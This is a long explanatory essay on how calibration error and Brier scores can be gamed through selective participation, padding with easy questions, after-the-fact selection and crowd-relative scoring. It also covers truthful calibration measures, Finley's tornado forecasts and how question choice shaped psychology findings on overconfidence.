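# Gaming calibration scores through selective participation and cherry-picked questions

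## How forecasts are scored and where the choice of questions enters

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a possible event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A scoring rule grades the forecast by comparing that number with the outcome. Weather services, forecasting tournaments, psychologists who study confidence and developers who test AI systems use the average grade over many events to measure forecasters' performance. This average depends on both the forecasts and the events included. A forecaster who can choose which of the available questions to answer (selective participation) can therefore improve the average without forecasting any better. Other people can also raise or lower it by choosing questions that favor or disadvantage the forecaster (cherry-picked questions).

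People have worried about manipulation for as long as these scores have existed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written for the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950) described forecasters who were "hedging" or "playing the system" by reporting whatever the grading formula rewarded instead of what they thought would occur. His remedy works well against dishonest numbers, but a few lines of arithmetic show why it doesn't protect against a convenient choice of questions.

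### Calibration and calibration error

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities agree with frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration error condenses the disagreement into one number, and lower is better. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, write the standard version as

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_p \frac{n_p}{T}\,|\hat p - p|,$$

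where $T$ is the number of forecasts, $n_p$ is how often the forecaster said $p$, and $\hat p$ is the share of those events that happened. Suppose someone says 70% ten times and six of the events happen, then says 20% ten times and four happen. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, each covers half the forecasts, and the calibration error is 0.15.

A low calibration error is weak evidence of skill. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Over any even number of days, both have a calibration error of zero, although only the first distinguishes rainy days from dry ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a language model that reports 0% confidence in every answer has zero calibration error if all its answers are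 wrong and the maximum error if they are all correct.

Calibration error also doesn't reward honesty. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each probability exactly almost never repeats a number, so every forecast forms a group of one, the observed frequency in each group is 0 or 1, and the calibration error is at least 1/3. A forecaster who ignores all the information and says 50% each time has an error that shrinks towards zero as the events accumulate. Analysts usually sort similar forecasts into bins, which makes the problem milder, but Hartline and colleagues show that constant forecasting still has the advantage with binning.

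Gokul and colleagues describe a trick that comes closer to padding a record with easy questions, although the list of questions stays fixed. A forecaster faces a block of fair coin flips, then a block of events that certainly will not happen, then a block that certainly will. Honestly reporting 50% for heads on every flip leaves a small error, since the flips rarely split exactly in half. If too many come up heads, the forecaster can also report 50% on some of the impossible events until exactly half the events in the 50% group have happened, which brings the error to zero.

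Better formulas can remove some of this. Hartline and colleagues constructed a calibration measure whose expected value is lowest when forecasters report honestly, provided all forecasts are made before any outcome is known. When outcomes arrive one by one between forecasts, Gokul and colleagues proved that no measure can have exactly this property and still reliably distinguish calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones, though a measure can come extremely close. Both results concern what to report on a given list of events.

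### The Brier score, the log score and propriety

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Brier's own formula adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large and range from 0 to 2. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions and the ten forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On the 0 to 1 scale, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

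The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if the forecaster gave that outcome 100% and negative otherwise, so higher is better. The score heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the help page of a public forecasting site, a forecast of 99% scores −0.01 if the event happens and −4.6 if it does not. Moving to 99.9% raises the score by less than 0.01 in the first case and lowers it by a further 2.3 in the second. Some papers, including *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), drop the minus sign and treat the result as a penalty.

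Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the exaggerated one.

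For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let $p$ be the probability the forecaster believes and $q$ the probability they report. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$
$$= p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so any departure from honesty makes the expected score worse.

This proof takes the question as fixed. The forecaster picks $q$, while $p$ comes with the question, and the proof never compares expected scores across questions or with the result of leaving a question blank. Propriety therefore determines what a forecaster should report once they answer, but not whether they should answer. Metaculus restricts its advice in the same way, saying that a forecaster should predict exactly what they believe "on any question". Waghmare and Ziegel likewise compare two forecasters by their average scores over the same cases. That condition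 fails when people answer different questions. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that scoring rules use only the reported forecasts and do not account for which questions a person chose.

### The part of the score that belongs to the question

Reporting honestly removes the term $(q-p)^2$ and leaves $p(1-p)$, the lowest expected Brier score any report can achieve. This minimum is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0099 for an event with a 1% chance, a difference large enough to outweigh serious errors. A forecaster who says 10% for events that really have a 1% chance is wrong by a factor of ten but still has an expected score of 0.018, far better than the 0.25 of someone who judges coin tosses perfectly. The log score has a similar limit, −0.69 for the coin toss and −0.06 for the 1% event.

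A related quantity appears when one takes a whole record apart. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, review a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution}.$$

Uncertainty is $b(1-b)$, where $b$ is the base rate, the share of events in the record that happened. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Resolution, which Merkle and Hartman call discrimination, is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. It grows as the forecaster better separates events that happen from those that do not.

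Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, half of which resolve "yes". The forecaster says 90% on 50 of them, and 40 resolve "yes". On the other 50 the forecaster says 10%, and 10 resolve "yes". Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01, because each forecast differs from the observed frequency by 0.1. Resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, because the observed frequencies of 80% and 20% each differ from the base rate by 0.3. The Brier score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.17.

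The uncertainty term is the score of a person who forecasts the base rate every time. It depends only on the outcomes, so Merkle and Hartman attribute it to the forecasting environment, "as opposed to the forecaster". (They use the 0 to 2 scale, which doubles all three terms.) The term is identical for competitors who all answer the same questions, so it cancels out when their scores are compared. It does not cancel out when they answer different questions, and Merkle and Hartman say their method cannot directly handle such records.

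Subtracting the uncertainty term does not fully correct for differences in difficulty, because the base rate is a crude measure of it. A set of fifty events that each have a 1% chance and fifty that each have a 99% chance has a base rate of 50% and an uncertainty of 0.25, the same as a hundred coin tosses. Yet anyone who knows which events are which expects a Brier score of 0.0099, and the decomposition counts the difference of 0.24 as resolution, which improves the forecaster's rating. The forecaster deserves that credit if telling the two groups apart took expertise, but not if any newspaper reader could have done it.

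The true probability $p$ is also hard to determine, since it depends on what a forecaster could know. In Foster and Hart's alternating weather, someone who has missed the pattern sees each day as a coin toss and scores 0.25, while someone who has spotted it scores 0. A low Brier score on a single record may therefore come from knowledge or from easy questions, and it is often impossible to tell which from the record alone.

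### Who does the selecting

A forecaster can shape the set of questions behind a score by skipping some, an author by writing them, and a publisher by deciding which results to show. The most important factor is whether they make these choices before or after the outcome is known.

Forecasters normally have to choose which questions to answer before the outcomes are known. They can answer each one honestly, and the score remains proper on every question answered, but their choice still changes the average because the best expected score is lower for more predictable events. Someone who honestly answers equal numbers of questions about coin tosses and 1% events expects an average Brier score of 0.13. Dropping the coin tosses lowers that to 0.0099.

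Question authors influence scores more subtly. In the online exchange *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions*, one participant suggested that a forecasting firm could build a reputation by learning to ask questions that look harder than they are. Another replied that this becomes less practical once clients supply the questions. That is fair, but the clients then choose what is asked.

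Authors can also choose questions that make a forecaster look worse. Phan and colleagues built *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions for AI models, and tried to filter out questions that existing models could answer. They call the resulting low accuracy "partially by design". They also reported high calibration error and interpreted it as a sign that models fail to recognise the limits of their abilities. Some of that error could come from the filter. If a calibrated model is 70% confident on each of 100 questions, it gets about 70 right. Removing those leaves about 30 questions on which the model is 70% confident and always wrong. The real filter was much less severe, since it relied on earlier models and the same model can answer differently on another attempt. The models may well have been overconfident on any question set, but we can't tell by how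 much from their results on a filtered one.

Publishers can choose which forecasts to examine after seeing the outcomes, and this does more damage than skipping because the scoring rule is no longer proper. If a newspaper examines forecasts only for events that happened, the Brier score becomes $(1-q)^2$ and the best report is 100%, whatever the forecaster believes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with 10,000 simulated observations of a numerical quantity. An ideal forecast used the true mean for each case, and a deliberately bad "extremist" forecast added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the average squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecast and 6.96 for the extremist. Among the largest 5% of observations the ranking reversed, with 2.12 for the ideal forecast and 1.61 for the extremist, and it also reversed under the log score.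 The problem is worst where forecasting is hard, since the ideal forecast kept its lead even among the extremes when the quantity was highly predictable.

Grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome avoids making a calibrated forecast look biased. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives a supermarket example. The products that sold no units on a given day all had forecasts above zero, so even calibrated forecasts seem too high when only those products are checked. If the check instead covers all products with expected sales of five, average sales will be about five when the forecasts are calibrated.

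None of these mechanisms requires bad intent. Gaming means choosing questions or results for their effect on the score, while specialisation means choosing questions where one knows more than others do. A participant in the same online exchange argued that tournament forecasters look for this kind of edge rather than for easy questions as such. Selection can also be accidental. A person whose record consists entirely of 1% events would have the same score whether they were chasing a low Brier score, studied rare disasters for a living, or joined a site in a week when it had little else open. Merkle and colleagues found that good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones, so selection can also be evidence of ability.

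Pooling questions with different base rates can make forecasters look more skilled than they are, even when nobody chose the questions with the score in mind. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine two islands where weather forecasting is impossible, so the best anyone can do is state each island's long-run frequencies. Suppose the temperature exceeds some threshold on 90% of days on one island and on 10% of days on the other. Forecasts of 90% and 10% have a Brier score of 0.09, while always stating the pooled base rate of 50% gives a score of 0.25. An analyst who pools the islands and compares these scores concludes that the forecasters have removed 64% of the error, although they have removed none within each island. Hamill became interested in the problem after publishing an evaluation of wind forecasts in which a standard measure showed far more skill five days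 ahead than experience would suggest.

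## What a forecaster gains by choosing the questions

### Padding a record with easy questions

Suppose a forecaster answers 50 hard questions, says each time that the chosen answer has a 90% chance of being right, and gets 35 right. The forecaster is overconfident, since answers given 90% were right only 70% of the time, and the calibration error is 0.20. Each right answer contributes 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one 0.81, so the average is

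$$\frac{35 \times 0.01 + 15 \times 0.81}{50} = 0.25,$$

no better than saying 50% every time.

The forecaster now adds 100 questions with near-certain answers, says 90% on those too, and gets them all right. That makes 135 right answers out of 150, or 90%. The calibration error drops to zero and the average Brier score drops to 0.09, although the forecaster is no better at hard questions than before.

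The forecaster is almost sure of the answers to the easy questions, so labeling them 90% misreports that confidence. Honest labels near 100% would put the easy questions in a separate group, leaving the 90% group with 35 right out of 50 again. The average Brier score would still fall further, to about 0.083, because a right answer adds less to the score when its label is higher. A forecaster can therefore improve the average Brier score just by choosing easy questions, but has to misreport confidence to reach perfect calibration by padding.

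| Record | Right answers among those given 90% | Calibration error | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard questions at 90% | 35 of 50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| The same, plus 100 easy ones at 90% | 135 of 150 | 0 | 0.09 |
| The same, plus 100 easy ones at 100% | 35 of 50 | 0.067 | 0.083 |
| 50 hard questions at 70% | none given 90% | 0 | 0.21 |

Honest padding also lowers the calibration error, from 0.20 to 0.067, because the formula weights each group by its share of the forecasts and the hard questions now make up only a third. A chart of forecasts against outcomes would still show the overconfidence, but a single averaged number makes it look mild. The last row shows a forecaster who corrects the overconfidence by saying 70% on the hard questions, which improves the Brier score by 0.04, a quarter as much as padding does.

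The more confidence a forecaster claims, the more sure answers they need to hide their overconfidence completely. A forecaster who says $c$ on $n$ questions and is right on a share $h$ of them must also say $c$ on $n(c-h)/(1-c)$ questions they are certain to get right. That is 100 questions in the example, but it would be 1,450 if the forecaster had said 99% on the hard questions.

Rewording can produce easy questions on almost any subject. *Can you cheat the Brier score?*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical rival to Metaculus that copies its question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but changes the year to 2020. Equally skilled people would score better on the rival site because the earlier deadline leaves less doubt. The essay adds that overconfidence about near-certain events can take a long time to show up in scores. Someone who says 100% for events that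 have a 99% chance still has an 82% chance of a perfect score after 20 forecasts.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

A record can also fill up with easy questions because the event being forecast is rare. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that he issued forecasts twice a day from March to May for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, each stating whether conditions favored tornadoes. The pooled results were as follows.

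| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured success by the percentage of correct forecasts, which was (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that a person who always said "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, without studying the weather. He objected that Finley had treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult. Only 28% of the tornado forecasts came true, compared with 99.1% of the forecasts of no tornado, which made up 96% of the record. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page on an Australian weather research site, notes that some districts had 100% accuracy for the whole three months.

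Finley could have raised his percentage of correct forecasts by discarding information. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, considers what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin after each tornado forecast and changed it to "no tornado" on tails. He would have correctly forecast about 14 tornadoes instead of 28, yet his percentage would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%.

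Even so, Finley had real skill. The odds that he had forecast a tornado were 28 to 23 when one occurred and 72 to 2,680 when none did. The first odds are about 45 times the second, whereas random forecasts would give a ratio of about 1. The true ratio could be higher, because Finley regarded the reports from his 800 or so stations as incomplete, and some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

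Gilbert proposed a score that leaves out the correct "no tornado" forecasts and subtracts the hits expected by luck. With 100 tornado forecasts and 51 tornadoes in 2,803 cases, luck would produce 1.8 hits, so the score is

$$\frac{28 - 1.8}{100 + 51 - 28 - 1.8} = 0.216.$$

The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (0.549) and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which he had raised a false alarm (0.026), giving a score of 0.523. Always saying "no tornado" scores zero by either method.

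Both scores also limit the gain from adding easy forecasts. If Finley had added enough correct "no tornado" forecasts for places that never have tornadoes, his percentage correct would have approached 100%, but Gilbert's score could have risen only to 0.228 and Peirce's only to 0.549. The two scores rate Finley differently because Gilbert's formula weighs the 72 false alarms against the few tornado forecasts, while Peirce's divides them by the many quiet occasions. Finley covered every district and period in the program, so nothing suggests he chose easy cases. He also maintained that "no tornado" forecasts required careful study.

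### When skipping a question improves the score

Forecasters who choose their questions can skip the hard ones, which has the same benefit as padding with easy ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out exactly which questions a forecaster should skip to get the best average Brier score. Their result applies even to a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event.

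An honest forecast of an event with probability $q$ has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$, which is highest, and therefore worst, for a coin toss. Suppose a forecaster's average so far is $p(1-p)$, with $p$ below one half. Answering a question about any event with a probability between $p$ and $1-p$ worsens the average in expectation, because $q(1-q)$ is larger than $p(1-p)$. For example, a forecaster with an average of 0.16, which equals 0.2 × 0.8, should skip every event with a probability between 20% and 80%. Even the best possible forecast of an event with a known probability of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, so answering would worsen the average in expectation. Some AI models follow a similar rule and decline to answer when their confidence is too low.

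Some forecasts make the average worse whatever happens. Let the current average be $b^2$. A forecast of $p$ below 50% scores best when the event does not happen, and that score, $p^2$, is still worse than the average if $p$ is larger than $b$. The same reasoning applies above 50% with the outcomes reversed, so a person with an average better than 0.25 loses by making any forecast between $b$ and $1-b$. For an average of 0.16, $b$ is 0.4. A forecast of 45% scores 0.2025 if the event does not happen and 0.3025 if it does, and both are worse than 0.16.

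| Average Brier score so far | Honest forecasts that worsen it in expectation | Forecasts that worsen it whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | none |
| 0.21 | 30% to 70% | 46% to 54% |
| 0.16 | 20% to 80% | 40% to 60% |
| 0.09 | 10% to 90% | 30% to 70% |
| 0.0475 | 5% to 95% | 22% to 78% |

The incentive to skip questions is strongest for forecasters with good scores. A beginner with an average of 0.25 has no reason to avoid any question, provided the forecasts are honest and accurate. The range of questions to skip also widens as a forecaster follows the rule. Someone who starts at 0.16 and then answers only questions with a 10% chance will move towards an average of 0.09, where those questions no longer improve the score.

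Sempere and Lawsen connect this with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to help. The advice is sensible for a forecaster with limited time, but skill at finding easier questions doesn't help people who need an answer to a particular one. Sempere and Lawsen argue that a scoring system should not reward that skill.

### Scores relative to the crowd

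A natural remedy is to compare people only on questions they share. The relative Brier score subtracts the crowd's score from the forecaster's on the same question, so negative numbers are good. Suppose an event has probability $p$, the forecaster says $p$ and the crowd says $c$. The expected relative score is

$$p(1-p) - \left[p(1-p) + (c-p)^2\right] = -(c-p)^2.$$

The score no longer includes a term for the question's own unpredictability. A forecaster now earns the same reward for correcting the crowd by a given amount on a coin toss as on a 1% event, and no longer gains anything by padding a record with questions on which everybody agrees.

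The forecaster still has a reason to be selective, because the crowd is further off on some questions than on others. According to Sempere and Lawsen's third theorem, a forecaster who wants the best *average* relative score should answer only when the expected relative score is better than the current average. Suppose the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows the event will not happen. Saying 0% earns −0.0025. (The paper prints half that figure.) Sempere and Lawsen say good forecasters tend to average below −0.05, so this perfect forecast would worsen their average. By the formula above, someone averaging −0.05 gains only when the crowd is wrong by more than 22 percentage points.

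This selectivity isn't necessarily bad, as Sempere and Lawsen acknowledge, since it may send forecasters to the questions where the crowd most needs help. But it leaves forecasters no reason to make small corrections. Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them solves this, because a relative score of −0.0025 then counts as a small gain. CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site for policy questions, used a sum.

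A sum has the opposite fault, since it gives people a reason to answer every question, including those they know nothing about. Sempere and Lawsen's fourth theorem concerns relative scores that subtract the average of the other forecasters' Brier scores. Suppose one person forecasts 20% and another 60%. If the event happens, they score 0.64 and 0.16, for an average of 0.40, while a third person who copies their average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If the event does not happen, the first two average 0.20 and the copyist scores 0.16, so the copyist beats the average by 0.04 either way.

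The proof uses the convexity of the Brier score, which means that the score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores. The copyist's gain equals the variance of the other people's forecasts, so it is zero only when they all agree. If the baseline is instead the Brier score of the crowd's combined forecast, copying that forecast earns zero, the same as not participating.

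Metaculus' points system at the time also encouraged copying, because people generally lost points only if they were both confident and wrong. Sempere and Lawsen write that one of them, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, judged that someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by repeating the community median without thinking. They also found that at least one forecaster in the top 10 had done worse per question than the community. They think copying has some benefit for newcomers, who get practice and may improve the crowd forecast with small adjustments. But when copyists don't return to update their forecasts, the crowd forecast reacts more slowly to news.

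A forecaster could also cheat outright on relative scores by registering puppet accounts that make terrible forecasts on the same questions, which makes the crowd look worse and the forecaster better. Sempere and Lawsen note that this works best on questions that few other people have chosen. Platforms have responded to these incentives with rules for skipped questions and rewards for participation.

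### Choosing when to predict and for how long

A forecaster who can also choose when to predict and what period to cover can be nearly right without knowing anything about the subject. Drucker (2011), in *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty*, studied a game in which an opponent fixes a long sequence of 0s and 1s, then reveals it one digit at a time. Once during the game, at a moment of their choosing, the forecaster picks a number $N$ and predicts what share of the next $N$ digits will be 1s. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and design the sequence to defeat it, but must fix the sequence without seeing the forecaster's random choices. Drucker proved that, if the sequence is long enough, the forecaster can get as close to the true share as desired, with a probability as close to 100% as desired.

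The random choices are essential. In Drucker's illustration, a frog wants to cross a road along which at most one car will ever pass. A frog that crosses at a fixed minute will be hit if the car arrives then, but one that picks one of 100 minutes at random has at most a 1% chance of being hit.

For a sequence of $2^k$ digits, the method has three steps:

1. Pick a block length at random from 2, 4, 8 and so on up to $2^k$.
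2. Divide the sequence into blocks of that length and pick one at random.
3. Watch the first half of the block and predict that the second half will have the same average.

Qiao and Valiant (2019), in *A Theory of Selective Prediction*, gave a simpler proof that the expected squared error of this method is at most $1/k$. The bound holds because a sequence has a limited amount of variation, so it cannot vary a lot at every scale. If the two halves of a block have averages $a$ and $b$, the squared error is $(a-b)^2$, which is four times the variance of the two half-averages around the block's average. Averaging these variances within each scale and adding the results, from the whole sequence down to pairs of digits, gives the variance of the individual digits. This equals $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the share of 1s, and is at most 1/4. The average squared errors at the $k$ scales therefore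 add up to at most 1, so a scale picked at random has an expected squared error of at most $1/k$.

The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has eight digits, so $k$ is 3. Predicting the second digit of a pair from the first gives the largest possible error, 1. In blocks of four or eight, the halves have the same average, so the error is 0. The expected error is therefore 1/3. For 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, the error is 1 in the block of eight and 0 in the smaller blocks, so the expected error is again 1/3.

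The guarantee improves very slowly. With about a million digits, $k$ is 20, so the bound on the squared error is 0.05, which corresponds to a typical miss of 22 percentage points. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes $2^{100}$ digits, or about $10^{30}$. Qiao and Valiant also constructed sequences on which every method has an expected error of at least $1/(64k)$, so a cleverer strategy could improve the constant but not the rate. The result is therefore more useful as a warning about what accuracy proves than as a way to cheat. In Qiao and Valiant's example, a person must predict the stock market's average return at some point in the next $n$ days but may choose both the day and the period, so a good forecast is weak evidence of insight.

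Taking away either part of the choice removes the guarantee. Qiao and Valiant describe three ways this can happen:

- The forecaster always predicts at the same time. The opponent tosses one coin and repeats the result for every later digit. The best prediction is 50%, and the squared error is always 0.25.
- The forecaster always predicts over the same number of digits. The opponent builds the sequence from blocks half that long, each made of identical digits chosen by a coin toss. Every prediction period then contains a whole block that the forecaster has not seen.
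- The forecaster chooses the time but must predict the average of everything that remains. The opponent uses one coin toss for the first half of the sequence, another for the next quarter, another for the next eighth and so on, which always leaves a large unseen block ahead.

In all three cases, no matter how long the sequence is, some sequence produces an expected squared error of at least 1/64, which means a typical miss of at least 12 percentage points. A tournament organizer can therefore rule out this strategy by fixing either the date of the forecast or the length of its period.

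Real forecasters usually have only partial freedom to choose when they predict. Liu and Qiao (2025), in *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity*, let the forecaster start a prediction only at certain permitted times, as when people want weather forecasts only before outdoor plans. If the $m$ permitted times are evenly spaced, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to $1/\log m$. If the gaps between them keep doubling, the error does not approach zero, however many permitted times there are. The error depends largely on how long a run of consecutive gaps is compared with the longest gap in it. With doubling gaps that ratio always stays below 2, so one unseen gap can make up most of any period the forecaster picks. Liu and Qiao also constructed a case with far more permitted times, spaced in a pattern like the Cantor set, in which the error still does not approach zero.

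### Why calibration error rewards misreporting

A forecaster can look calibrated with even less freedom than this. Drucker describes a 1998 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra about a person who knows nothing about the weather but must give a probability of rain every day. By choosing the forecasts partly at random, this person can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. Scoring by calibration error can also give knowledgeable forecasters a reason to hide what they know.

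*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of misreporting sure events to offset unlucky coin flips. Events arrive in groups of three, with a fair coin flip (where heads counts as happening) followed by an event that certainly will not happen and one that certainly will. The strategic forecaster says 50% on the flip, then 50% again on the impossible event after heads or on the certain event after tails. Exactly one of the two events forecast at 50% in each group therefore happens, so the calibration error is exactly zero.

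With 300 events, an honest forecaster's expected calibration error is only about 0.013. The strategic forecaster avoids this small error by falsely forecasting 50% for 100 events whose outcomes were certain, which doubles the average Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167. The padding example uses the same technique, but with false forecasts of 90%.

Forecasting the base rate is a simpler way to hide information. Hartline and colleagues proved that, for the calibration measures known before their own, replacing every forecast with the average of all the forecasts never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. With the standard formula, this is because pooling lets overestimates in one group cancel underestimates in another. The forecaster in the previous section said 90% on 50 questions and 10% on another 50, when the true shares were 80% and 20%. Saying 50% on all 100 would have cut the calibration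 error from 0.10 to zero but worsened the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.25.

A forecaster gains most from hedging this way over short periods. Suppose five days have a 90% chance of rain and five have a 10% chance, and the forecaster knows which are which. Honest forecasts have an expected calibration error of 0.118, because five days are too few for the frequency of rain in each group to settle near 90% or 10%. Saying 50% every day ignores what the forecaster knows about each day, but its expected error is only 0.065 because the frequency of rain across all ten days is more predictable. Over a long period, both errors approach zero and the advantage disappears.

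### Calibration measures that reward honesty

The Brier score rewards honest reports, but it cannot replace a calibration measure, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts of coin flips score 0.25. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore looked for a measure whose error becomes negligible for correct forecasts as events accumulate but stays large for wrong ones. They also wanted honest reporting to give the lowest expected error, a property they call truthfulness.

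Haghtalab and colleagues grade a random selection of the events, with each event having a 50% chance of inclusion, and average the result over all possible selections. They score each selection with a smoothed calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts alike. A forecaster can no longer offset past errors precisely, because a selection will often include an error without the false forecast meant to offset it, or the reverse. They proved that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest error any strategy can achieve. A forecaster may still gain something from strategy, but the gain no longer grows without limit, as it can under the older measures.

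Gokul and colleagues proved that exact truthfulness is impossible when outcomes arrive between forecasts, and they trace the problem to rare runs of bad luck. Suppose a forecaster says 50% on ten coin flips and none comes up heads, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The next ten events are certain to happen. A forecaster who honestly switches to 100% ends with a calibration error of 0.25, while one who keeps saying 50% ends with zero. Any measure that reliably separates good calibration from bad must give the dishonest report a better score after some unlucky run. The expected gain can be tiny because such runs are rare. Gokul and colleagues come close to full truthfulness by ignoring errors small enough to be chance and adding a small amount of the Brier score.

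Truthfulness can also conflict with the interests of people who act on the forecasts. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) examines measures which guarantee that, if the error is low, these people do almost as well as they would by acting on the overall base rate. An existing measure with this guarantee encourages forecasters to exaggerate their uncertainty. Qiao and Zhao proved that no measure can combine the guarantee with truthfulness and low error for correct forecasts in every situation. They designed a measure, again one that grades random selections of events, that comes close to combining all three when the true probability of each event includes some random noise.

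Full truthfulness is possible when people make all their forecasts before seeing any outcome. Hartline and colleagues' measure picks a random cutoff between 0 and 1 and separates the forecasts below it from those above. Within each group it adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of events, and averages over all cutoffs. Its expected value is

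$$\text{error against the true probabilities} + \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1-p_t).$$

Honest forecasts make the first term zero, and no forecast can change the second. The same argument shows that the Brier score is proper, but in both cases it holds only for a fixed set of questions, because the second term depends on which questions are in the set. An honest forecaster expects an error of 0.0025 on 100 coin tosses and 0.0001 on 100 events that each have a 1% chance.

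Padding works on this measure too. The 50 hard questions from the start of this section, where the forecaster gave 90% confidence and got 35 right, have an error of 0.04. Adding 100 questions the forecaster is sure to get right lowers the error to 0.0044 if they are labeled 100%, and to zero if they are labeled 90%. The proof of truthfulness compares different reports on the same list of questions, so it doesn't apply when the forecaster can add to the list.

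When a question has more than two possible answers, a forecaster may be able to choose which answer is graded, even if the list of questions is fixed. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) considers forecasters who give probabilities for several answers but are graded only on their confidence in the top one. The paper shows that a truthful measure for yes-or-no events stops being truthful when applied to that confidence. Suppose a forecaster believes that three answers have chances of 50%, 40% and 10%. Reporting 35%, 40% and 25% makes the second answer the top one, and the 40% confidence still matches the forecaster's belief. That answer's contribution to the unavoidable part of the error is proportional to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the honest top answer, so the forecaster gains slightly by backing an answer that is less likely to be right.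 The paper gives a corrected measure that restores the incentive to report honestly.

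## How the choice of quiz questions changed findings on overconfidence

In psychology experiments on overconfidence, researchers choose the questions and participants answer all of them, so participants can't improve their scores by adding easy questions or skipping hard ones. Their calibration still depends on what the researchers ask, and a long dispute about whether people are naturally overconfident was largely about how researchers had picked their quiz questions.

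### The standard quiz

In the usual experiment, participants answer general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants. They also state how confident they are in each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The researchers then subtract the percentage of right answers from the average confidence. If people are 80% confident on average and get 65% right, they are overconfident by 15 percentage points.

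Through the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists kept finding overconfidence on such quizzes. Rewards, clearer instructions and advance warnings did little to reduce it. Many researchers blamed flaws in thinking, such as a tendency to search memory for evidence that supports an answer already chosen. Some groups, however, show little or no overconfidence. Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* mentions expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters, who get regular feedback on their judgments.

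### Random pairs of German cities

In *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991), Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued that the problem lay in the questions. In their theory, a person who doesn't know an answer looks for a clue and reports how reliable that clue usually is. If the question is which of two German cities is larger, one clue is that only one of them has a soccer team in the Bundesliga, the top division. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. Someone who follows the clue and reports 91% confidence will be calibrated on a random selection of these pairs.

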